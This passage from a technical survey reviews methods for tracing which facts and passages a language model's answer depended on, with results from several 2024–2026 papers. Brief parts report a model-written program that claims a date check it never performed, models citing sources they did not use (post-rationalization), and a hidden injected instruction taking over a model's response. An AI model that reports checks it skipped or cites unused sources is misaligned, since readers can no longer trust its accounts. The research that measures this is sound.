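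They apply the same definition to missing results by adding facts instead of removing them. If the database contained neither a certificate nor an express desk, it wouldn't return "in time", but adding either one would make it do so. Each missing fact would therefore have a responsibility of 1 for the missing result, whereas each has a responsibility of only 1/2 for the returned result when both are present.

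### Withdrawing conclusions when a premise goes

Some programs reason over a long period and have to update their conclusions as facts change. Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system for this purpose in 1979. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that a problem solver draws inferences and the truth maintenance system records them.

The system records each inference as a justification, which lists the beliefs that the inference used. Arrival on 13 March has one justification, containing F1 and F2. Same-day clearance has two, one with F4 and one with F5. If the company withdraws F2, the system follows the justifications forward and withdraws the arrival date, the delivery date and the claim. If the company withdraws F4 instead, clearance still has its other justification, so nothing else changes.

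In Doyle's system, a justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. "Three days at customs" can therefore depend on there being no certificate and no express desk, and the system adopts that conclusion when both are gone. The problem solver still has to compute the new delivery date if it hasn't already.

De Kleer's version labels each conclusion with the minimal consistent sets of assumptions from which it follows. For "in time", these are the same two sets as the minimal witnesses. The system can also store both a 10-day and a 12-day crossing, marked as assumptions that can't both be true. Once the problem solver has worked out both cases, a reader can switch between them without a new calculation. This works only for values that someone thought of in advance.

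### Dependencies in an agent's memory

Truth maintenance systems receive their justifications from the problem solver. An AI agent that remembers months of conversation usually lacks them, because people seldom explain what their plans depend on. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which tries to recover these dependencies from the conversation.

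In their example, an agent remembers that a user is free on Friday afternoon and that a review at 3 pm is feasible, and it is about to schedule the review. The user then mentions a flight on Friday afternoon. This contradicts the first memory but not the second, so an agent that corrects only contradicted memories could still schedule the review.

StateGraph first updates the memories that the new message contradicts. It then looks for pairs of memories where one might depend on the other, using clues such as a shared event, a tool call that turned one into the other, or a word like "because". For each pair, a language model considers a counterfactual question: if the premise no longer held and all other evidence stayed the same, would the other memory still hold? StateGraph labels the dependency accordingly:

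- **Strict:** the other memory fails without the premise.
- **Weak:** the premise contributes, but without it the other memory is either undetermined or still has enough support.
- **None:** the other memory is unaffected.

When a premise fails, StateGraph withdraws a strictly dependent memory only if it finds no independent support for that memory. A weakly dependent memory without other support becomes "uncertain". Only strict dependencies pass the change on to further memories.

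In one test case, a parcel was addressed to 12 Elm Street. The courier label was based on that address, a Thursday delivery estimate was based on the label, and an email announcing the delivery was waiting to go out. The customer then changed the address to 88 Oak Avenue. StateGraph withdrew the label, the estimate and the email, but kept an unrelated note about a gift.

These rules can have an odd effect when more than one fact is enough to support a conclusion on its own. With F4 and F5 both in memory, same-day clearance depends only weakly on each. If the agent loses F4 and then F5, clearance becomes "uncertain" rather than withdrawn, and the change doesn't reach the delivery date. StateGraph would avoid this only if it tested the link to F5 again after the agent lost F4.

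The language model answers the counterfactual question by judging whether the remaining evidence would justify the memory without the premise. The agent is not rerun with the premise removed, as it would be in an ablation. The labels therefore describe how the premises support the memory, not what influenced the agent when it formed the memory.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 50 cases of their own, including 40 in which a change affects other memories. They scored the withdrawals with F1, which penalises both wrong and missed withdrawals. They reimplemented CUPMem, another memory system, themselves. The "steps" columns show F1 by chain length, and the last column shows how many memories the system withdrew but should have kept.

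| System | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 or more steps | Wrongly withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 5.2% |
| StateGraph without the counterfactual question | 75.6 | 64.3 | 54.0 | 19.0% |
| StateGraph without passing changes on | 71.2 | 38.4 | 17.9 | 7.0% |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 10.6% |
| Language model with the full history and no graph | 64.2 | 43.1 | 25.7 | 29.0% |

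The advantage of an explicit graph grows with the length of the chain. This is plausible because a new message about a flight or an address needn't mention anything several steps away. But each length has only 10 to 15 cases, and the team ran no significance tests and didn't record how many runs it made. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposes the dependencies and checks them, so it can make the same mistake in both steps.

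The graph is also far from complete, because the search for candidate pairs finds only 62.5% of the dependencies that the benchmark lists. The withdrawals can still score higher than the graph, because a missing link causes no error if the memory it leads to should stay unchanged. People find the task hard too, and the annotators agreed only moderately on the type of dependency (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

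### GraphRAGProv: from text to query and back

Documents present a similar difficulty, since a database can't run a query on ordinary prose. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, use a language model to translate both the text and the question into formal languages, and leave the derivation of the answer to a database. Take the question of which country the director of the film *Kafr Kasem* comes from:

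1. A language model reads the source paragraphs and writes facts as triples of subject, relation and object. From "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director" it can extract (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese).
2. The model also quotes the words behind each part of the triple. An ordinary program finds the exact position of each quotation in the text, and asks the model for a correction if it can't find one.
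3. Each extracted fact receives an identifier. If two passages state the same fact, each occurrence has its own identifier.
4. The language model translates the question into SPARQL, a query language for such graphs.
5. The database runs the query and returns "Lebanese". A second program, NPCS, rewrites the query so that the database also computes the how-provenance, here id1·id2. One identifier stands for the film's director and the other for his nationality.
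6. A reader can select either identifier and see the fact and the words in the source that it came from.

The language model doesn't write the final answer, and the system has no fallback if the query returns nothing. Other programming languages can serve the same purpose. *PAGR* mentions a system by Gann and Gertz that turns retrieved passages into programs in Prolog, a logic language. The record of each program's run links its steps to the sources.

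El Amrani and Galárraga tried GraphRAGProv on 400 questions from two benchmarks that require combining several facts, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

| Stage reached | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| The query ran | 200 | 198 | 398 |
| The query returned an answer | 193 | 134 | 327 |
| Complete trace back to the text | 193 | 118 | 311 |

These numbers measure how often a trace was available, not how often the answers or the traces were right. The conditions were also unusually easy, because the model received the correct passages, so the system didn't have to search for them, and it saw the expected answer while it built the graph and wrote the query. Even so, the system produced no answer for a third of the MuSiQue questions.

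El Amrani and Galárraga discuss four cases in detail:

- For *Meesaya Murukku*, the question was which country the film's director is from. The answer, India, was correct, but the word "Indian" in the cited passage described the film and not the director.
- For the game *Labyrinth*, the question was when its publisher ceased operating. The answer, 1986, was correct and the passages supported both facts that the query used. But the query never established that the company, Acornsoft, had published the game.
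- For Aldobrandino, the question was when his father was born. The graph contained the father and his birth date, but under two different identifiers for the same man. The query couldn't connect them and returned nothing, which also left no trace to inspect.
- For the Caledon River, one passage was enough for the answer, although the benchmark lists two as necessary.

The trace of the query is faithful by construction, because the database produced the answer by combining exactly the facts in the polynomial. In all 311 cases, the answer matched an ordinary run of the query. The translations aren't guaranteed to be faithful. A reader can check whether "Indian" describes the director, but can't see why the model took it that way. The trace also doesn't show why the *Labyrinth* query omitted the publisher. The model had seen the answer 1986, so it may have written a query that would return it,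 which would be post-rationalization.

Keeping the language model out of the final step also helps ensure that the facts sufficient to produce a result support it, because the query's rules determine which facts are enough. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) instead looks for minimal pieces of text from which a language model still gives the same answer. Some of these pieces reproduce the answer without justifying it, and according to the paper, only a person can ultimately tell which pieces justify it.

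### Can checking replace faithfulness?

In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher argue that how a model reached a claim may not matter if a reader can check the evidence for it. They want AI systems to return each answer with an evidence structure that people or other programs can check without trusting the model. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at a claim, and the context of justification, in which others test it. The model's reasoning belongs to the context of discovery, so it plays no part in the test.

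Their example of the number 474,397,531 makes a strong case. A language model stated that it is prime and produced a Pratt certificate, a short proof that anyone can check. If N is the number, the certificate gives the factors of N − 1, which are 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and another number, a = 46,305,020. The checker confirms two things:

- a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N.
- a^((N−1)/p) does not leave a remainder of 1 for any of the primes p = 2, 3, 5 and 251.

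Together these mean that the powers of a go through N − 1 different remainders before they repeat. None of those remainders shares a factor with N, so no number from 1 to N − 1 does, and N must be prime. The proof is valid whether the model found a by calculation, by luck or in its training data.

Further facts can overturn most everyday conclusions, though they can't overturn such a proof. Suppose the user's prompt also said that a strike would close the port from 12 to 15 March. A model could ignore the strike and present the usual trace from F1 to F5. Every link would pass a check, even though the cargo would be late. A reader would find the error only by looking at what the trace leaves out.

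*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) found a related gap in agents that search a graph of connected information. Removing the items an agent had cited substantially changed its answers and made them less accurate, so the citations often named evidence that mattered. But items the agent had visited but not cited could also affect the answer. Checking only the cited items would confirm that they support the answer but miss the effect of the others.

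Bowers and Ludäscher do include a search for gaps. Another language model identifies standard objections that the evidence doesn't address, such as whether a legal precedent really resembles the new case, and sends the answer back for revision. This could reveal the strike, but only if a model detects it. The paper outlines the framework without testing how well it works.

Bowers and Ludäscher's second example also shows that a program can report a check it never performed. A language model read 164 pages of briefs in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, a US Supreme Court case, and turned them into a graph of 40 arguments with 92 links. It then wrote a program to verify the graph. The program tests whether every link connects two existing arguments. It also prints that it has verified the arguments' chronological order, but the code before that message compares no dates. Bowers and Ludäscher invite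 readers to look at the code and decide whether they can trust it. The prime number example didn't have this problem, because the team could use Lean, an established proof checker that the model hadn't written.

Checkable evidence can show whether to believe one claim, but, as with the answer from habit, it doesn't predict the model's next answer. A saved query is more useful here because it computes the answer as well as documenting it. If the company changes F2 to 12 days and runs the same query, the database will no longer return "in time". If the user asks the language model again instead, that result isn't assured, because the model will write a new query and may leave out the deadline, just as it left out the publisher of *Labyrinth*.

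## How can one test which passages an answer depended on?

When a language model reads the five cargo facts and answers directly, there is no query or polynomial to inspect. An investigator can still change the prompt, run the model again and compare the results. The methods below remove passages but don't replace them, so they don't test flips. None of them needs the model's weights, but some need token probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

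### Removing one passage at a time

In leave-one-out ablation, the investigator removes one passage, runs the model, puts the passage back and moves on to the next. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define a passage's score as the fall in the logarithm of this probability:

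score of passage i = log p(answer | question, all passages) − log p(answer | question, all passages except i)

Suppose the model gives "in time" a probability of 0.9 with all five facts and 0.3 without F2. With natural logarithms, F2's score is log 0.9 − log 0.3, or about 1.1. A score of 0 means removing the passage doesn't change the answer's probability, and a negative score means the passage made the answer less likely. The model only computes how probable the original answer is after the shortened prompt, without writing a new answer, so the score doesn't depend on which words it would pick on a new run.

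If the model follows the calculation in the trace, F1, F2 and F3 score high, but F4 and F5 each score 0, because either one alone is enough for same-day clearance. A reader who deleted both because of their scores would change the answer to "late".

### ContextCite: removing passages at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, remove many passages at once, in random combinations. Their method works as follows:

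1. Split the text into passages, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random mask, a row of 0s and 1s with one digit per sentence. A 0 removes the sentence and a 1 keeps it, with equal chances.
3. Run the model on the remaining text and compute the probability p of the original answer.
4. Convert p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, but a logit can be any number, so a linear formula can predict it more naturally.
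5. Repeat this for a number of masks, such as 32.
6. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from the mask, with one weight for each sentence. The fitting method, LASSO, shrinks the weights and sets many of them to zero. The weights are the sentences' scores.

In one example, 32 masks were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of masks needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

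A simplified version shows what the fit does with F4 and F5. Keep F1 to F3 in every prompt, record 1 if the model answers "in time" and 0 if it doesn't, and leave out the shrinkage. (The logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, so the example uses the outcomes themselves.)

| F4 | F5 | Outcome | Fit: 0.25 + 0.5·F4 + 0.5·F5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 1 | 1.25 |
| Kept | Removed | 1 | 0.75 |
| Removed | Kept | 1 | 0.75 |
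| Removed | Removed | 0 | 0.25 |

The outcome averages 1 when F4 is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so F4's weight is one half, and so is F5's. This improves on leave-one-out because both facts now appear in the result. But the weights suggest that removing either fact alone would lower the outcome half as much as removing both, when it would not lower it at all.

The weights also don't show whether the answer needs both facts or would hold with only one. If customs required both the certificate and the express desk, the outcomes would be 1, 0, 0 and 0. The fit would again give each fact a weight of one half, and only the constant would change, from 0.25 to −0.25.

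The ranking of all five facts is more informative. Assuming that the model never answers "in time" without a necessary fact, the same kind of fit over all 32 possible masks gives the three necessary facts, F1, F2 and F3, a weight of 3/16 each, and F4 and F5 a weight of 1/16 each.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many passages contain the same information. They suggest leaving out a few masks when fitting the formula, then checking whether it predicts their results. This check would reveal the problem in the table above, because every prediction is off by 0.25.

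The ContextCite paper evaluated its method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries, using the small models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. The other checked whether the scores predicted the effect of new random masks. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, text similarity and two methods that look inside the model. One of those two used attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. It did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

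ContextCite's scores measure influence, so a high-scoring passage may not support the answer. When the team hid an instruction in the text and it took over the model's response, ContextCite ranked the instruction as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time. To look for errors, the team also gave Llama-3-8B the highest-scoring passages for its own answer and asked whether they showed that the answer was correct. This separated right from wrong answers better than giving the model the whole text.

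Scoring an answer sentence by sentence can hide a dependency. Suppose the model writes, "Delivery will be on 13 March. That is in time." ContextCite scores the second sentence with the first still in place, so the model can take the date from the first sentence even when F1 and F2 are missing. Both facts may then score near zero for "in time". Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with a birth year followed by an age. A trace built from such scores would need a link from the second sentence to the first.

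### AttriBoT: making the runs cheaper

ContextCite's 32 runs make an explanation about 32 times as expensive as the answer. Leave-one-out needs one run for each passage and one for the full text, which can be even more for a long document. AttriBoT reduces the cost of leave-one-out in several ways:

- **Caching:** removing the tenth passage doesn't affect the model's calculations for the first nine, so the program saves and reuses them. This avoids about half the work and leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding.
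- **Working in stages:** the program first removes whole paragraphs, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. For ten paragraphs of five sentences each, keeping the top two means ten runs on the full text and ten on a much shorter one, instead of 50 on nearly the full text.
- **Using a smaller model:** a small model from the same family computes how probable the large model's answer is. It can supply the scores itself or select passages for the large model to test.

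Liu and colleagues report that these techniques together can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. At that speed, scoring the passages takes a thirtieth as long as writing the answer.

The shortcuts are approximations. On examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a paragraph's score agreed closely with the sum of its sentences' scores (a correlation of 0.97). F4 and F5 would be an exception if they were the only sentences in a paragraph, because their scores would add up to 0 but removing the paragraph would overturn the answer. The smaller model carries a different risk. Its scores show what it depends on to assign the answer a high probability, and the large model may depend on something else.

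AttriBoT aims to reproduce the leave-one-out scores, so it also gives F4 and F5 zeros. Two systems described in 2025 and 2026 instead return sets of passages that are enough for the answer, rather than scores for each passage.

### BLIP: a small text that gives the same answer

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* presents a system called BLIP, whose developers are helping journalists extract officers' names from more than 3,500 police files on the use of force. A file can run to dozens of pages, and the journalists often read all of it to check one answer.

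BLIP looks for a "verifiable provenance", a set of sentences from the text that is enough for the same model to give the same or an equivalent answer. The whole text always qualifies, so BLIP also requires the set to be minimal, meaning that removing any one sentence changes the answer. When two answers differ in wording, a language model judges whether they are equivalent. On 2,000 pairs of sentences with known labels, models made this judgement correctly about 94% of the time.

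Starting from the full text and testing every sentence in turn took more than two hours per question on scientific papers, at over 100 times the cost of the answer. BLIP therefore searches in two phases. It first divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and the answer, using either text similarity or a language model. It then finds a number of top-ranked blocks that reproduces the answer, in one of three ways:

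- Bottom-up search adds one block at a time until the answer returns, which is cheap if a few blocks are enough.
- Top-down search tries the top half of the ranking and then keeps halving the range of possible numbers, which is cheaper if many blocks are needed.
- Adaptive search starts bottom-up and switches to top-down after about eight blocks.

The second phase removes sentences from these blocks, working backward from the end so that the program can reuse its calculations for the earlier text. It can try removing one sentence at a time, or one, then two, then four, returning to one whenever the answer changes. BLIP repeats this phase until a complete pass removes nothing.

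With the cargo facts in order, the second phase starts by removing F5, and the model still answers "in time". Removing F4 as well would change the answer, so F4 stays, as do F3, F2 and F1. The result is {F1, F2, F3, F4}, one of the two sufficient sets. If the express desk came before the certificate in the prompt, BLIP would return the other set. The set a reader sees therefore depends on the order of the facts in the prompt, and the result doesn't show that another set exists. BLIP can search for more sets on request, but it may not find them all.

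A minimal set can also leave out information that the full answer had to take into account. Suppose the prompt also contains the notice of a port strike (F6) and a message that the union has called it off (F7). Removing F7 alone changes the answer to "late", so BLIP keeps it at first. Removing F6 doesn't change the answer, so BLIP drops it. On the next pass, BLIP can drop F7 too, and it returns F1 to F4 with no mention of a strike. In tests with three models on three datasets, adding random parts of the original text to a minimal set preserved the answer in 81% to 98% of cases. In the rest, the added text changed the answer, as restoring F6 without F7 would here.

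BLIP was tested on seven datasets, five of which consist of ordinary text and have 500 questions each. The table gives the results with GPT-4o mini for text-similarity ranking, adaptive search and removal in growing groups.

| Dataset | Average text length in tokens | Share of text returned | Cost relative to the answer | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 8,972 | 3.3% | 1.3 times | 8.0 |
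| NL_DEV (Wikipedia) | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1 times | 8.3 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia, several facts) | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1 times | 4.0 |
| CUAD (contracts) | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4 times | 9.8 |
| PubMedQA (medical texts) | 891 | 11.3% | 1.2 times | 4.2 |

The times exclude preparing the text for ranking. Computing time is low mainly because most runs use only a small part of the text and can reuse earlier calculations.

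BLIP's selections reproduced the answer in every case because its search keeps only selections that do. Three other models were given the question, its answer and the numbered text, and were asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. The sentences they named reproduced it in only 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash, averaged over the five text datasets. The 10% of the text most similar to the question and answer reproduced the answer in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset.

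A failure in this test doesn't mean a named sentence was irrelevant, since the model may have used it together with another sentence it didn't name. The model may also need text that a person doesn't. In one case, BLIP kept an earlier mention of Amazon, which the model needed to identify the company in "we employed 29,239 people". Readers already knew the company and found the extra text unnecessary. In a small study, eight people rated BLIP's selections 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages found by similarity.

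The other two datasets, on films and restaurants, each have 100 questions about tables of 64,000 tokens, and the rows needed for each answer are known. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of questions, depending on the dataset and difficulty. Models asked to name the rows themselves got them exactly right for 58% to 83%. This is good evidence that BLIP finds the supporting rows when only one set is correct. The evidence is weaker for cases like F4 and F5, where several sets are correct and the model may have used any of them.

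### RUBEN: rules that hold for every combination

*RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that produces if-then rules about retrieved documents, such as "If the prompt contains documents 2 and 5, the model always recommends an ineffective treatment." The user chooses the "then" part, which can be any property of the output that a program or a language model can check. A rule can therefore cover a whole type of error and not just one wording.

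A rule is stronger than a result from BLIP because the output must have the property whenever the prompt contains documents 2 and 5, either alone or with any of the other retrieved documents. RUBEN looks for minimal rules, meaning that no smaller set of documents would also make a valid rule.

In the cargo example, the condition could be that the model answers "in time". If the model follows the calculation, RUBEN's minimal rules are {F1, F2, F3, F4} and {F1, F2, F3, F5}, the same sets as the minimal witnesses in a database. The two rules show that the certificate and the express desk are alternatives. If the prompt also contains the strike notice and its cancellation, F1 to F4 are no longer a valid rule, because adding only the notice to them changes the answer to "late". The rule must also include the cancellation, which BLIP left out.

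*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying search and also defines rules about missing documents. Suppose the condition is that the model doesn't give the answer "in time". The minimal rules then match exactly the removals that overturn the answer: the condition holds whenever F1, F2 or F3 is missing, or whenever F4 and F5 are both missing.

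The search starts with all the documents and removes more of them at each stage. If a set fails the condition, the program can skip every smaller set within it, because a rule based on a smaller set would have to hold for the larger one too. For the cargo, the program runs the model once with all five facts and five times with one fact missing. The answer stays the same only when the missing fact is F4 or F5. That leaves one set to test, F1 to F3, which gives "late". The search therefore takes seven runs instead of the 32 needed to try every combination.

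At worst, the search has to try all 2ⁿ combinations of n documents, which is 1,024 for 10 documents and more than a million for 20, so it suits a handful of retrieved documents better than the hundreds of sentences in a contract. A rule also covers only combinations of the documents that the search started with, and may no longer hold if the retrieval program later finds another one.

### What a removal test can prove

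If removing a passage reliably changes the answer, the answer depended on some feature of that text. Showing that a set of passages can reproduce the answer is weaker evidence, because the model may not have used them. In an extreme example from *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, a model asked for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 answers 3, and it gives the same answer when the text contains only the number 3. Under the paper's definition, that one number is a minimal provenance. In another example, the question is when a scientific paper was published, and one set that gives the right year is a reference to a different paper. The developers therefore recommend BLIP for questions that involve finding and combining facts, and not for averages or questions that depend on something being absent.

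The model may also know the answer already. If it answers "Berlin" without any documents, a retrieved page about Germany can score near 0 in ContextCite even though it supports the answer, and BLIP's smallest sufficient set is empty. These results show that the model didn't need the page, but it may still have taken the answer from the page on the original run. For the model that answers "in time" from habit, an empty set is correct and shows that the trace doesn't describe the model.

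Removing text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence changes the meaning of "he" from Charlie to John. The answer might change because the third sentence now means something different, and not because the second is missing. ContextCite also removes half of the text on average, so many of its prompts are unlike anything a user would write. Its weights describe the model's behaviour across all these prompts and may be less accurate for small changes to the original one. Replacing the removed text with a placeholder is one alternative, but the model may react to the placeholder as well.

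Leave-one-out and ContextCite don't sample new answers, but they measure the probability of the exact original wording. If the answer was "in time, thanks to the express desk", removing F5 makes that wording unlikely even though the model would still say "in time". BLIP avoids this problem by comparing meanings, but it has to generate a new answer for each test, and that answer can vary by chance. Its developers asked each of 500 questions from three datasets 50 times at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. On average, 97% to 99.8% of the runs agreed in meaning with the most common answer. At higher temperatures, each test would need repeated runs. Rorseth and colleagues also warn that RUBEN's rules may differ from one run to the next.

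Agents are harder to test because they call the model several times before giving a final answer. If the investigator removes the carrier's brochure only from the last prompt, the test misses any effect the brochure had on which tool the agent called earlier. If they remove it at the start and rerun everything, the agent may search differently and find new documents, so the missing brochure is no longer the only difference between the runs. BLIP covers only a single call and leaves longer processes to future work.

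Even a perfect set of removal tests can't show which of two possible causes produced the effect, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks. One model might check for a certificate first and another for an express desk, but if both gave the same answer to all 32 combinations of the five facts, every method described here would return the same results for both.

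## Do a model's citations name the sources it used?

Removal tests require extra runs of the model, which few readers can do. Readers usually get citations instead, numbered markers that the model writes after a sentence to identify a passage in its prompt. A citation is correct if the passage supports the sentence, and faithful if the passage influenced what the model wrote in that sentence.

In the Berlin example from Wallat and colleagues, a model that answers from a stored fact and then finds a document to match gives a correct but unfaithful citation. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the carrier's brochure gives no crossing time and only calls the ship "our fastest on this route". If the shipping agent writes "10 days" because of that phrase, and would have written "12 days" without it, citing the brochure is faithful but incorrect. (Under the stricter definition that Wallat and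 colleagues use, it wouldn't be faithful either.)

Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for matching passages to cite. Wallat and colleagues regard these citations as unfaithful by design. It is less clear whether citations are faithful when a model reads the passages first and writes the citations as part of its answer.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

If a citation shows where a statement came from, adding irrelevant text elsewhere in the prompt shouldn't move it. Wallat and colleagues used this idea in 2024 to demonstrate post-rationalization in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them:

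1. They gave the model questions from Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia, together with five retrieved passages each.
2. They took a short cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document.
3. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered document for that statement.

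| Altered document | Altered prompts | Model cited it for the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 12% |
| Relevant according to the model, but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 55% |

The 57% figure covers only citations of documents that the team had altered for the test, not citations in ordinary answers, although the paper's summary describes the result as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized. The figure also seems to leave out prompts where the model didn't repeat its original statement. The model repeated it in only 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the 12% figure for random documents is 116 out of 936, about 70% of the 1,344 prompts. If the 57% was calculated the same way, the model cited the altered document in about 36% to 40% of all prompts of that kind. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so it may have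 added the altered document while still citing the original one.

### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then appended four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

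A model might sometimes cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which the model gets the same prompt without those words:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The control has a different effect for each kind of passage:

- **Relevant but uncited:** taking out the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model didn't cite the passage there. The control rate is therefore 0 as long as the model's output doesn't vary by chance, and the planted words account for the whole measured rate.
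- **Random:** the experiment also swaps in a passage from another question, so the control needs new runs. Without the planted words, the models cited the foreign passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.
- **Cited for a different statement:** the model already cites the passage somewhere in its answer, so the control rate is 100% if any citation counts. With the planted words, Qwen cited these passages in 79% to 90% of cases, which looks like rampant post-rationalization but is below the control. Counting only citations for the matching sentence gives attributable rates of 11% to 20%.

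The 57% comes from passages that were relevant but uncited, so the control doesn't reduce it. Wallat and colleagues say they looked for citations of the planted statement; if they had counted any citation of the document, the 55% would mean little. The control does undermine their use of repeated statements as a filter. The four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted, because the model had written them in the first place, so their return doesn't show that planting had any effect. Khan and Bhuyan count every case, whether or not the words return.

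Khan and Bhuyan found rates of 3% to 15% for Qwen with relevant but uncited passages. The two studies differ in the model, the choice of words to plant and the number of citations allowed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. The 57% is best read as the rate at which one model followed planted words under particular conditions, not as the share of all citations that are unfaithful.

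### Rewarding right answers doesn't improve citations

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other teams developed from the same Qwen model. Those teams used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher reward. The reward was based on comparing the final answer with a reference answer, though R-Search was also rewarded for some steps of its search. The table shows how often each model's citation moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage, using about 500 questions from each dataset.

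| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That rate fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but across all three Wikipedia datasets, Qwen's citation moved in 145 of 1,123 cases, closer to one in eight.

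The only statistically significant difference between an agent and the original model is R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they were trained to search in several steps. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the original model. With these caveats, the result is expected, because the reward does not penalize an agent for attaching the wrong citation to a correct answer.

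Khan and Bhuyan mention that a model that moves its citation may simply be following the instruction to answer only from the passages, since the newly cited passage does contain the words they planted. They didn't check by hand how often this explains a moved citation. Even if it never does, a moved citation doesn't show that the answer came from a stored fact. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article both times, in which case its original citation was faithful and only the new one was wrong. The experiment shows that a citation can follow matching words, which makes it poor evidence of where an answer came from, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

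### Changing the fact in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test where a model's answer came from. They choose a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask again. If the model reports the false value, it must have used the passages. If it repeats the original value, they treat the answer as coming from memory.

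The test used 800 questions from the dataset ASQA. Where the test was conclusive, the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models answered from memory in 1.2% of cases, the largest in 13.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B in 15.7%. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. A reader could therefore infer almost nothing about where an answer came from by seeing that it had a citation.

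The rates depend on how far the new value is from the true one. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved a date by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% when they moved it by 18 to 40 years (the range used for the main results), and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model that relies on a passage with a believable date may reject the same passage when the date is absurd, and the test would then count its answer as coming from memory. In the original prompt, the passage and the stored fact usually agree, so either one alone may have been enough to produce the answer.

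Small editing mistakes also affect the results. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages' text but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

Abbas and colleagues also tested a program that checks whether a passage supports a sentence. It did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. Part of the failure lies with the checker, because the edited passages no longer contained the original value. None of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its 35 answers from memory contained the value in the answer, so a reliable checker should have rejected those citations. Abbas and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary prompts,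 where even a perfect checker would approve both kinds of citation, but it doesn't fit this test.

### How citing can separate from answering

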